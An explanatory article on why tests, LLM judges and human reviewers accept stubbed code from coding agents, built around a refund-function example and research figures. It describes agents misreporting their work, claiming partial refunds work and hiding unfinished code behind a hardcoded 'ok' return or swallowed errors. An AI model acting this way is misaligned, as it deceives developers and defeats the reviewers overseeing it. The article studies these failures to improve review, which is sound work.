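# Why human reviewers and language-model graders accept stubbed implementations

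## What counts as a stub, and how a change gets accepted

A stub is code that has the name and interface other code expects but does not do the required work. Programmers have long written stubs on purpose, so that a program can compile and run while somebody writes the missing part. Coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands to carry out a programming request) also leave stubs, and some of these reach the user as finished work. A stub usually has to get past automatic tests, a second language model that grades the change, and a human reviewer first. Whether it does depends a good deal on the kind of stub and on what information each check has.

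### A refund function with a part missing

Take a shop whose order service can charge and cancel orders but cannot refund them. A developer asks an agent to add refunds, and says that staff must be able to refund an order in full or in part. The agent answers with a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description that someone reviews before it joins the main code. The reviewer sees the change as a diff, a display of the added and removed lines with a few unchanged lines around them:

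```diff
@@ -41,3 +41,11 @@ shop/orders.py
 def cancel(order):
     order.status = "cancelled"
     return "ok"
+
+def refund(order, amount=None):
+    """Refund an order in full or in part."""
+    if amount is None:
+        payments.refund(order.charge_id, order.total)
+        order.status = "refunded"
+        return "ok"
+    raise NotImplementedError("partial refunds")
```

Full refunds work. A call such as `refund(order, 15)` stops with an error. Now suppose the agent had ended the function differently:

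```diff
+    if amount is None:
+        payments.refund(order.charge_id, order.total)
+        order.status = "refunded"
+    return "ok"
```

This second version always returns "ok", whether or not any money has moved. Someone who tries to refund 15 euros of a 40-euro order sees no error, but the customer doesn't receive the money.

With either version the agent delivers the same two tests:

```python
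def test_full_refund_returns_ok():
    assert refund(paid_order(total=40)) == "ok"

def test_full_refund_sets_status():
    order = paid_order(total=40)
    refund(order)
    assert order.status == "refunded"
```

It also delivers a work report, its own account of what it did:

> Added refund support to the order service. Staff can now issue full and partial refunds. All tests pass.

For both versions, the last sentence is true and the middle one is false. False claims like this are not rare. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of 16,118 episodes in which a developer had corrected or pushed back against an agent.

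### What each form leaves in the code

The first version carries an explicit marker, so anyone who searches the code for `NotImplementedError` or `TODO` will find it. For its labelling, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines unfinished code by markers of this kind: an empty body, a not-implemented error, or a return statement next to a comment that defers the work.

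The second version is a hardcoded return, a stub that returns a fixed, plausible value instead of computing one. Nothing in the code marks it as a stub. Patel and colleagues deliberately excluded bare constants from their definition unless a placeholder comment or similar wording came with them, since a constant may be exactly what the function should return. That rule is sensible for a labeller, but it means that the code alone can't show whether this constant is a stub, and a reader also has to know that the developer asked for partial refunds.

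A swallowed error is harder to classify. The agent might have written a real call for partial refunds and wrapped it like this:

```python
    try:
        payments.refund(order.charge_id, amount)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return "ok"
```

If the payment provider rejects every such call, this behaves just like the hardcoded return, though it looks much more like a real implementation. Patel and colleagues use the term "silent fallback" for similar code that suppresses an error or substitutes a default so that the caller gets no signal. They classify it as a difference in behaviour, not as incomplete work. The distinction is blurry, because a handler that hides a rare network fault is poor error handling, but one that hides the failure of every call turns the function into a stub.

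The agent could also write a complete refund function and never connect it to the button that staff press. The function itself has nothing wrong with it, and the only sign of the problem is a missing call somewhere else. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two agents rebuild a data table as a reusable library for Angular, a web framework. In five of 18 runs, the library contained code for features such as sorting or column resizing, but the demonstration page had its own copy and never called the library. When the researchers replaced one of these uncalled resize functions with an empty one, all 29 resize tests still passed. The same replacement in a library that the page did use made 12 of the 29 fail. An uncalled function isn't strictly a stub, since it has a body, but it belongs with the others because the developer still doesn't get the working part they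 asked for.

A missing branch leaves no sign. If the agent had written `refund(order)` with no amount parameter, a reviewer would have no line to search for and no constant to question. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler case from Django, a Python web framework. The agent was asked to reject values other than true and false in a certain kind of query. It added a guard that tested whether the value was in `(True, False)`. This looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still gets through. To study such gaps under controlled conditions, Guo and colleagues also deleted one piece from each of a set of correct patches: an import, a branch, or the implementation behind an interface that they kept. They call the missing branch the hardest case because the code still runs and nothing in its syntax shows the omission. Much of the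 available evidence concerns this wider class of omissions, which includes stubs.

### When a stub is legitimate

None of these forms is a fault in itself. Python's *Built-in Exceptions* reference gives two proper uses for `NotImplementedError`. A base class may raise it in an abstract method that other classes have to fill in, and a programmer may raise it during development to show that the real implementation "still needs to be added". *A-JIT* (2026) describes a programming language, Bosque, with a dedicated "hole" construct for unfinished code, so that tools and agents can find the gaps without relying on comments. Patel and colleagues made stubs by emptying function bodies and keeping the signatures, then gave the skeleton to agents as a starting point.

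The first refund version would be acceptable if its work report said that full refunds work and that partial refunds raise an error and still need to be written. The developer could then merge it or send it back. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build software from incomplete requirements, instructs agents to check their work against the requirements before delivery and "honestly identify anything unfinished". The fault is presenting the stub as finished, and to detect it a reviewer has to compare the request, the code and the report.

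### From the agent to the merge

Tests are usually the first check on a change. A test runner executes the test functions and counts failures, without using the request, the diff or the report, so a line of code can affect the result only if some test reaches it. No test in the example supplies an amount, so both versions pass. Developers know in principle that a pass has limits. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how people oversee coding agents. Participants could hand off a feature only after it passed a set of hidden checks, and the instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality.

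If the team uses an LLM judge, it reviews the change next. The judge is a language model that decides whether the work is correct or complete. Its input varies. Guo and colleagues tried the agent's final summary, the patch, the full trace (the record of the agent's steps, commands and outputs), and versions that a pipeline had organised for the judge. In the refund case, a typical judge would get four pieces of text: the request, the diff, the line "2 passed" and the work report. Unless it also has tools to open files and run code, it can't call `refund(order, 15)` and see what happens.

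The human reviewer opens the pull request and sees the work report as its description, the diff, the passing tests and perhaps an approving comment from the judge. The reviewer could run the code and try a partial refund, but the procedure doesn't require it. The hosting service checks only whether the tests passed and somebody approved, then adds the change to the main code, even though nobody has tried to refund 15 euros.

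### Catch, false acceptance and over-rejection

Three rates describe how well a human or model reviewer judges changes. The catch rate is the share of defective changes that the reviewer rejects, the false acceptance rate is the share of defective changes that the reviewer accepts, and the over-rejection rate is the share of acceptable changes that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer can only accept or reject, the catch and false acceptance rates add up to one. They can add up to less in the work of Guo and colleagues, who also allowed the answer "uncertain". The catch rate means little without the over-rejection rate, because a reviewer who rejects every change has a perfect catch rate. Figures from different works are not always comparable, because some works count smaller units than whole changes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), for instance, defines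 false acceptance as the share of absent checklist items that the judge marks as present.

What a team finally cares about is how many of the changes it merged are stubs. Let p be the share of stubs among submitted changes, a the false acceptance rate for stubs and r the over-rejection rate, and assume for simplicity that every change that is not a stub is acceptable. Then

share of stubs among accepted changes = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)(1 − r))

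Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes and 100 of them are stubs, so p = 0.10. A reviewer with a = 0.5 accepts 50 of the stubs. With r = 0.1 the same reviewer accepts 810 of the 900 good changes. Of the 860 accepted changes, 50 are stubs, or about 5.8%. Holding r at 0.1 and varying the other two gives:

| Share of stubs submitted (p) | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
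| 0.10 | 1.2% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| 0.50 | 10.0% | 35.7% | 50.0% |

In the right-hand column, the reviewer accepts 90% of the stubs and 90% of the good changes, so review doesn't change the proportion of stubs. The bottom row shows that when half of the submissions are stubs, a tenth of the merged changes are stubs even if a careful reviewer accepts only one stub in ten.

Realistic values of p are hard to find. *Decalage* (2026) reports that 27.8% of the functions that small language models generated under a general prompt were stubs, most of them with empty bodies. But that is a share of functions, and one change may contain many functions. The models were also far weaker than those behind commercial agents. Guo and colleagues report a figure per change for a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Of its 154 attempts to resolve real issues in open-source Python projects, 76 (49%) were omissions, which is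 close to the value of p in the bottom row, though omissions include much besides stubs.

When a change goes through several checks in sequence, the overall *a* is the product of the acceptance rates at each check, with each rate measured only on the stubs that passed the earlier checks. If the tests pass every refund stub, and the judge and the human each independently accept half, *a* is a quarter. If the judge and the human both rely on the same sentence in the work report, the human may accept nearly every stub the judge accepted, and *a* stays close to a half.

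A high false acceptance rate can have two quite different causes. The reviewer may be unable to tell stubs from finished work, or may see the difference well enough and still set the bar for approval too low. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people who have to pick out a faint signal, gives each a number. With H for the catch rate, F for the over-rejection rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

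d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Discrimination, d′, measures how far apart good and bad work appear to the reviewer. The threshold, c, measures how readily the reviewer accepts or rejects work, and a positive value here means a lean towards accepting. The reviewer in the worked example, with a catch rate of 0.5 and an over-rejection rate of 0.1, has d′ = 1.28 and c = 0.64. Moving that reviewer's threshold to zero would raise the catch rate to 0.74 and cut the share of stubs among accepted changes from 5.8% to 3.8%, but the reviewer would reject 26% of the good changes. Doubling d′ instead would cut the share to 1.2%, with the reviewer still rejecting only 10% of the good changes.

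A grader can become stricter or more lenient without changing how well it tells good work from bad. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against stated criteria. They varied how elaborately the recommending assistant described its own checking, and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the name of the restaurant it was about. The models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations throughout, but in the most susceptible model, wrong rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the description grew more detailed. Labelling the evidence greatly reduced this effect but did not remove it. The models could always see the evidence of each fault, whereas evidence of a missing branch in code is seldom visible. The shift here was also towards strictness, while judges of computer-use agents,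 which operate a screen by clicking and typing, tend to be too lenient. *OSReward* (2026) found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection across the judges it tested, although that ratio also depends on how many failed runs the test set contains.

For code, models seem to be poor at telling defective patches from acceptable ones. Guo and colleagues gave six models 122 patches, 90 defective and 32 acceptable, with organised but unchecked notes on the changed code, the requirements and possible gaps. GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the acceptable ones. The small Llama-3.1 8B rejected 70% and 75%. If a tenth of a team's submissions were defective and it merged whatever the model did not reject, 8.3% of its merged changes would be defective with GPT-4.1 and 11.8% with Llama, which is worse than the 10% it would get with no review. Changing the threshold for rejection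 would not fix this, because these models barely distinguish good patches from bad. When the models also received the results of the official hidden tests, GPT-4.1 classified all 122 patches correctly, and Llama rejected 98% of the defective patches and none of the acceptable ones. Reviewers of real work do not have such test results, so this is an upper bound, but it suggests that much of the problem was the information the models were given.

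## What a reviewer can and cannot see in a diff

A version-control program such as Git makes a diff by comparing the old and new text of each file, line by line. It finds a short set of deletions and insertions that turns the old text into the new, and marks deleted lines with a minus sign and inserted lines with a plus sign. By default, the diff includes only three unchanged lines above and below each change. *LAURA* (2025), which describes a system for writing review comments with a language model, gives this limited context as a reason why such models often lack the code they need. Files with no changed lines don't appear in the diff.

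The refund diff opens with the line `@@ -41,3 +41,11 @@`, which means three lines of the old file, starting at line 41, correspond to eleven lines of the new one. Those three lines are the `cancel` function, and the other eight are new. The reviewer doesn't see the first 40 lines of the file, where the function that charges an order might already deal with part payments. They don't see the `payments` module either, so they can't tell whether the payment provider supports partial refunds.

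Suppose the shop also has a file that connects web addresses to functions:

```python
# shop/routes.py
routes = {
    "/orders/charge": orders.charge,
    "/orders/cancel": orders.cancel,
}
```

If the agent forgot to add a line for refunds to the file that defines routes, staff can't reach the new function, however well it works. But the agent didn't touch that file, so the diff looks the same as it would if the route already existed. Another file might calculate monthly sales by counting every order as fully paid unless its status is "refunded". Partial refunds make that calculation wrong, so the agent needed to update this file too but didn't.

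When an agent edits an existing function, the diff doesn't show unchanged code elsewhere that calls it. If the agent had changed `cancel` to return `True` instead of "ok", the diff would show the new return value but not the callers that still compare it with "ok". *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that traditional review tools don't display which functions call which, so reviewers have to rely on intuition and incomplete knowledge.

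The diff also leaves out the request. In the refund example, the words "in full or in part" appear in the docstring only because the agent put them there. If it had written "Refund an order in full", the code, docstring and tests would all be consistent, and the reviewer would have to check the developer's request to find the mismatch.

### How much lies outside the changed lines

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,505 review comments on 200 pull requests from popular open-source projects. Engineers labeled how much code a reviewer needs to see to make each comment. For 754 of them (50%), the displayed block of changes was enough. Another 518 (34%) needed the rest of the file, and 233 (15%) needed other files or the description of the pull request. Language models wrote 1,114 of the comments, which engineers then confirmed. The count omits any problem that both the models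 and the original reviewers missed, so the true share of problems that require context outside the diff may well be higher.

Changes that cause bugs often leave alone a file that the fix later edits. In *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes*, Ramadhanty, Pârtachi and colleagues (2026) matched changes that had caused a bug with the changes that fixed it, in 17 Apache Software Foundation projects. In 45.6% of the pairs, the fix touched a file that had existed at the time of the original change but wasn't part of it. About half of these incomplete changes had missed only one file. The 45.6% applies only to changes known to have caused a bug, not to all changes. A fix may also touch a file that the original author had no reason to edit.

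A tool can use a project's history to help reviewers notice missed files. If developers usually change `orders.py` and `routes.py` together, the tool can warn the reviewer when only one has changed. Ramadhanty and colleagues found that rules of this kind could have identified 69.7% of the missed files. Kitabayashi (2026) points out in *GitCF* that such rules can't suggest code that has rarely changed together, and proposes also comparing the wording of past changes. Neither approach would help with the missing partial refund, because it belongs in a file that the agent did change.

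### Reviewing from the patch alone

Having the request doesn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues gave their model reviewers the issue text along with each patch. The patches came from the 154 GPT-5.4 attempts mentioned earlier, of which 53 were acceptable and 101 were defective. The defective attempts included the 76 omissions, nine patches that broke something that had worked before, and 16 attempts in which the agent changed no code.

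The researchers used 32 attempts on Django to settle their methods, and nine of these were omissions. Llama-3.1 8B, reading only the issue and the patch, accepted all nine. GPT-4.1 caught 27%, which probably means three of the set's eleven defects of all kinds, since no whole number out of nine gives that percentage. The models wrongly rejected almost nothing, because they accepted almost everything. Nine cases are very few, but the same weakness appeared in a larger group of 137 submissions that contained no code changes. Llama accepted 64 of them, and GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" on 126.

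In the Django example from the previous section, where the guard let the number 1 through, Llama voted to accept the patch all five times. The patch also included a new test that supplied 1 and expected an error, so the test would have failed. The agent tried to run it, but the test runner found no tests, and the agent finished anyway. A reviewer reading the diff sees a guard and a matching test, which make the patch look more careful than it is.

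The full trace includes the failed attempts to run the test, but it only moved the reviewer's verdict on this patch from "accept" to "uncertain". None of the six models achieved its best balance between catching defects and accepting good work with the full trace. Qwen-2.5 32B caught 17% of omissions when given the full trace. This is understandable, because failed commands also appear in the traces of correct patches. For one correct patch to a PHP tool, the agent's test commands failed because the test program wasn't installed where the agent looked for it.

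Guo and colleagues deleted one piece from each of 34 correct patches. In ten of them, they removed an implementation but kept its interface, which makes those ten stubs in the strict sense. These ten are the closest to the refund example, but Guo and colleagues don't give a separate catch rate for them, so their work doesn't show how often reviewers let a stub through.

Given notes that a program had compiled from the patch and the issue, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of the fifteen patches that lost a branch, Qwen-2.5 32B 40%, GPT-4 Turbo 13% and Llama 7%. When the researchers added a note naming the missing piece, all four models caught all fifteen. An empty section in the same place did not have this effect, so the improvement came from the note's content.

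In the refund case, the note "the function does nothing when the caller supplies an amount" would probably be enough for any of these models. But whoever writes the note must already have found the stub. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) produces such notes in hindsight, by giving a language model both the first version of a change and the version the project eventually merged, and asking why a reviewer might have wanted the difference. In one case the first version excluded some code on 32-bit iOS but failed to exclude it on Linux and Windows, and the model explained the build failure that could follow. A reviewer deciding on the first version doesn't have the later one to compare it with.

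The agent's own report sometimes reveals what it left out. It revealed 19 of 24 omissions that Guo and colleagues had planted, but this depends on the agent being honest.

### Notes that nobody has checked

Guo and colleagues tried to find the missing work in real patches automatically. Their program sorted the changed code, compared it with the requirements and added warnings about possible gaps. One warning for the Django patch was that the guard's way of testing for true and false "can be surprising for 0/1". When given this warning, Llama rejected the patch by five votes to none.

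Good patches attract warnings too. The notes on the correct patch to the PHP tool included warnings that the agent had modified a test file and that the program could not prove the issue was fixed. Both warnings were true but irrelevant to whether the patch worked. The next table compares the results of GPT-4.1 and Llama with those of four other models. All six reviewed the 122 patches that the researchers had set aside for measurement, first with notes like these and then with the official test results added.

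| Reviewer | Catch rate with notes | Over-rejection with notes | Catch rate with official results | Over-rejection with official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Given only notes, no model had a catch rate more than ten points above its over-rejection rate. The models that caught more defects mostly did so by rejecting more often. Size didn't help much, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 caught the fewest defects. Going from five votes to eleven from the same model improved the share of correct verdicts by only one to three points on average.

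The researchers also tested three of the models on 61 correct patches from a wider collection that included nine other programming languages and a second coding agent. With the notes, the models accepted 12, 5 and 7 of the 61, so few that a team would soon learn to ignore such a reviewer. GPT-4.1 mostly answered "uncertain", while Llama rejected 37.

### Evidence from running the code

In the right-hand columns of the table, reviewers had the results of the official tests, which also decided whether a patch counted as defective. A reviewer could answer correctly by repeating those results, so these columns measure only whether a model can read a test result and act on it. Even with the results, Qwen-2.5 72B rejected 47% of the acceptable patches. In a follow-up, Guo and colleagues examined 198 of its wrong rejections. In 173 of them, the model's explanation contradicted evidence it had quoted,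 typically by stating that the tests had failed next to a line showing that they had passed. They recommend having a program apply a clear test result directly, without asking a model to interpret it.

To replace the official tests, the researchers built a sequence of checks that a team could actually run:

1. If the patch changes no code, reject it.
2. If a static check, which analyses code without running it, finds an error that the patch caused, reject it.
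3. Have a language model write a test from the issue and the patch. Keep the test only if it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the new code, and reject the patch if the test fails or accept it if the test passes.
4. Give everything that remains to Llama-3.1 8B, which may answer "uncertain".

The rule in step 3 filters out tests that would pass whatever the agent did. For a Django issue about the permissions of uploaded files, the generated test found the wrong permissions on the old code and the right ones after the patch, which was correct. But a test can satisfy the rule and still miss the stub. In the shop, a test of full refunds fails on the old code, which can't refund anything, and passes on both versions of the new function. Similarly, another Django patch passed its generated test but failed the official ones. In the opposite error, a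 test was stricter than the issue required and rejected the project's own correct solution.

On 121 of the held-out patches, the sequence caught 76% of the defective patches and rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. On 59 attempts by a different agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 80% and 67%. Llama with unchecked notes had rates of 70% and 75% on nearly the same GPT-5.4 patches, so the gain is small. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy on patches where both methods reached a verdict. The sequence's main advantage was reaching a verdict more often.

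Most of the sequence's answers didn't come from running anything. Its first three steps settled only 36 of the 121 patches, and the other 85 went to Llama, which produced 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. The published rates also imply that the sequence accepted 19 patches, of which 15 (79%) were defective. Since 74% of the submitted patches were defective, a team that merged whatever the sequence accepted would have done no better than by merging at random.

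The generated tests had much the same problem. Only 30% of the patches that passed their test were acceptable, compared with 26% of all patches in the set. Of the patches that failed, 82% were defective. Guo and colleagues consider a failed test good support for rejecting a patch, though 74% of all the patches were defective.

GPT-4.1 also reviewed 40 of these patches with tools to read, search and run code. It reached a verdict on 55% of them and got 36% of those verdicts wrong, compared with 46% for the sequence of checks on the same subset. It issued less than one tool command per patch on average, so the result doesn't show what a reviewer could achieve by running the code extensively.

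### Whether more of the repository helps

If half of all review comments need more than the changed lines, an automated reviewer might do better with more code. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five models. Some received only the diff and the pull request's title and description, some also received three pieces of related code found by a search, and some worked through Claude Code, an agent that can look up any file in the repository. They measured recall, the share of confirmed problems that the reviewer found, and precision, the share of its comments that matched a confirmed problem.

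Without code beyond the diff, GPT-5.2 found 51% of the problems visible in the diff and 43% of those that required other files. The second figure is surprisingly high, given that the model couldn't see those files. This may be partly because it commented a great deal, since only 7% of its comments matched a confirmed problem. Qwen3-Coder had a steeper drop, from 34% to 18%.

In Zhang and colleagues' breakdown by type of problem, keyword search changed no model's recall by more than 1.3 points. Searching by similarity of meaning also made little difference, except that it lowered Qwen3-Coder's recall by three points. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the effect of search varies strongly between models. In their overall results, keyword search cut Claude 4.5 Sonnet's recall from 43% to 36% and roughly doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's precision. But the model names in that part of the overall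 results seem to be in the wrong order. Added up over all 1,505 comments, the breakdown gives Claude a recall of 43.6%, which the overall results list for GPT-5.2, and each of the other four models also ends up with a figure listed under a different name.

With Claude Code, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's precision rose to 40%, but its recall fell to 10%, and the other four models found between 3% and 5% of the problems. All five could open any file, including the equivalent of `shop/routes.py`, but did not report most of the problems.

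Giving a model well-chosen code in addition to the changed lines can help it a little. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, used 1,438 past review comments on Go programs. For the code behind each comment, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to list possible problems, then checked whether any item led a second model to make exactly the edit that the developer had made after the human review. This worked in 21.8% of cases when DeepSeek-V3 saw only the changed lines, and in 25.6% when it also saw the rest of the surrounding function and similar code from other files in the same change. The test is strict, since even the human comments led to the exact edit in only 36.1% of cases.

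In one of their examples, a new function for deleting a test resource looked fine in isolation but used an outdated interface. Another file in the same change created such resources through the newer interface, and once the model had that file, it suggested the correction. A reviewer of the refund function might likewise benefit from seeing a `charge` function that handles part payments.

More code did not always help. When Sun and colleagues also added the definitions of the names in the changed lines and the places that used them, the rate fell back to 24.9%. In one case, the model had flagged that a function for one type of connection carried the label of another, but it did not flag this after receiving the extra material. Randomly chosen code, however, raised the rate from 21.8% to 23.0%. Extra code of any kind made the model list about four problems per case instead of three, so some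 of the improvement may come from the additional guesses.

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, found a more consistent decline. Kumar asked eight models to find the problems that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests. The models found between 15% and 31% of them when given the diff and a short summary, and all eight did worse when Kumar added information about the surrounding code, then about the tests. The input was always between 2,000 and 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so this was a test of short excerpts, and a model with access to the full repository might behave differently. Together with the other two sets of results, these findings suggest that extra code helps only if it contains the particular fact the reviewer is missing, and that a general search rarely finds that fact.

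### File order and the size of the change

The order of files in a diff can also affect which defects reviewers find, and most review tools list files alphabetically by path. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 developers reviewed a change with one defect in the first file and another in the last. The developers spent less time on the last file and were less likely to find its defect. The paper says in one place that the last defect was 64% less likely to be found, and in another that the first was 64% more likely. Either would be a considerable effect. If half of the developers found the first defect, 18% would have found the last by the first wording and about 30% by the second.

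For the refund change, alphabetical order puts `shop/orders.py` before `tests/test_orders.py`. A reviewer has to read the tests to notice that none of them supplies an amount, and their attention may be lower by then. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers, and 63.9% were concerned that the default order might make them miss bugs.

Developers also say that large changes are harder to review, but the evidence for this is mostly opinion. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked 17 practitioners what they found difficult about changes that language models had made across several files. They mentioned mental overload, code that didn't match what they had intended, and code that looked the same on the screen even though the model's confidence in it had varied widely. In the refund function, too, the working branch and the hardcoded return both appear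 as ordinary added lines. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* adds that reviewers are more likely to miss a critical change when one pull request combines several unrelated tasks.

A smaller change or a better order would give the reviewer a better chance of noticing a stub on a line the diff displays. Neither would help with the missing route, because `shop/routes.py` isn't on the list of files.

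## Why missing work is harder to notice than wrong work

If the agent had handled partial refunds but passed `order.total` to the payment provider instead of `amount`, it would have paid out the wrong sum, and a reviewer could have pointed to that line and asked whether it was right. With the hardcoded return, there is no such line, so the reviewer has to think of partial refunds themselves, look for the code that pays them out, and realise that there isn't any.

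Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, turn this difference into a formal argument. Their subject is answer keys, the lists of answers that a grader should accept. A key can contain an answer that doesn't belong, or lack one that does. The argument runs as follows:

1. Give a reviewer a draft key and perfect judgement, so that they can tell whether any answer they name belongs.
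2. A wrong entry is there in the key. The reviewer goes through the entries, and one question exposes it.
3. A missing answer isn't in the key. The reviewer can ask about it only after thinking of it.
4. Now take two possible correct keys that agree about every entry in the draft and differ only in an answer that the draft lacks. Unless the reviewer names that answer, every question gets the same reply in both cases, so they can't tell whether the draft is complete.
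5. A review that only questions existing entries therefore removes the wrong ones and keeps the omissions, however often anyone repeats it.

One developer might want full refunds only, and another might want both full and partial refunds. If the agent writes `refund(order)` with no amount parameter, each line of the diff is correct for both developers. A reviewer who checks only whether each line is correct won't find out whether the developer who made the request wanted partial refunds.

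The argument assumes that the reviewer can't check every possible answer and doesn't know how many there should be. If the reviewer knows that the shop takes four payment methods and the diff has refund code for three, they can tell that one is missing before working out which. Chen and colleagues conclude only that a reviewer, whether a person or a model, can't prove that nothing is missing. The reviewer may still notice a particular omission.

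Missing work is often easier to notice in code review when the request names some of what should be there. If a request calls for refunds "in full or in part", the reviewer knows to check for partial refunds. It is still hard to notice missing work that nobody wrote down, such as a necessary change to the monthly sales calculation.

### Planted errors in answer keys

Chen and colleagues measured how much harder it is for models to notice missing words than wrong ones. They planted errors in 240 answer keys and asked models to repair them. Each key listed the words that fit a given meaning, according to WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. The model saw the correct key, a version with two wrong words added, or a version with two correct words removed, and had to name any words to remove or add.

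Qwen2.5 7B caught 71% of the added words and 10% of the removed ones. The 14B model caught 86% and 15%. The 72B model caught 38% of the removed words, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 additions to keys that were already correct, compared with about one for the smaller models. Some of its extra finds may have come from guessing more.

Synonyms are a matter of opinion, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with rules that a program can check, such as "contains a double letter". This time the reviewer was GPT-5.1, and it also saw all 15 words that the key could draw on, so it only had to go down the list to find an omission. It caught 94% of the planted wrong words and 64% of the planted omissions, but it also wanted to remove words from 64% of the correct keys and add words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 points for wrong words and 9 for omissions, and the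 second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On the synonym keys, GPT-5.1 scored 20 points for wrong words and minus 27 for omissions, which means it proposed additions to complete keys more often than it found the missing words in incomplete ones.

These results come from word lists, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that they apply to code. Reasoning, where a model works through intermediate steps before answering, may also affect the results. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 had to list every word that satisfied a rule. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.67 without reasoning and 0.98 with it. A model that can apply a clear rule to each candidate in turn seems to have little trouble. The researchers also asked for test suites, where the model has to work out correct behaviour from a written description. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably on this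 task but didn't help GPT-5.1. Most requests to coding agents are more like writing test suites than listing words that satisfy a rule.

### Finding deleted lines with the original at hand

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that models struggled to identify missing content even when they had the complete version for comparison and so shouldn't have needed to think of what might be missing. The researchers gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked which ones were missing. The 4,302 tasks covered poems, sequences of numbers and diffs from GitHub pull requests. In one diff, a table of character replacements had lost a single entry, but the code still looked normal.

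Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average score, an F1 of 71%. Pull requests were the hardest of the three kinds of task for the strongest models. Gemini scored 31% on them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning had the top score, 40%. An ordinary program that compares two files would get every task right.

Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three of the models, adding foreign lines instead of deleting real ones. These models had scored between 29% and 36% on deletions from pull requests, but they scored at least 86% on insertions. Part of the gap is due to the choice of material. The added lines came from the Harry Potter books, so they would stand out in a diff even if additions were not generally easier to notice than omissions. A plausible but wrong line of code would be a harder test.

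The researchers suggest that models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism that relates one part of a text to another. For each word, the model compares a query with a key for every word it can draw on, and draws most on the words whose keys match best. A deleted line leaves no key in the copy for a query to match. To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Scores on pull requests rose from 36% to 65% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 31% to 47% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 29% to 47% for Llama 4 Maverick.

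The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look and how many lines to find. That would make the task easier whatever the cause of the difficulty. Reasoning helped less, adding four or five points on pull requests for the two models tested with and without it. Some models' reasoning ran to several times the length of the document.

Newer models may well do better, but AbsenceBench's public page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first in June 2026 and had no scores for models released that year. Even a high score would not show that a model can notice missing code in a review, because the reviewer of the refund function has no complete version to compare with the diff.

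In code, `raise NotImplementedError("partial refunds")` is a similar marker: it appears where the missing work should be and identifies what is missing. The note about the missing piece in Guo and colleagues' experiments helped models in much the same way. An agent that replaces the error with `return "ok"` removes the marker without doing the missing work.

### Judges of clinical notes

The most detailed comparison of how models judge wrong and missing content comes from medicine. Some doctors now use software that transcribes a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. A second model can then compare the note with the transcript, much as an LLM judge compares a diff with a request. Fox, Markham and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes to test such judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). One note in each pair was intact, and the other had a single planted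 error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202.

The eight judge designs all used the same model with no reasoning. Some instructions told the judge only to check that the transcript supported everything in the note, while others also told it to look for anything important that was missing. The judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered once, or eight times with the results combined.

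The main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note below the intact version, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best design, which looked for missing facts, gave scores and answered eight times, had the highest score on both.

A real judge has no complete version of the same note for comparison and must assess each note on its own. When judging notes this way, the best design flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The yes-or-no version flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

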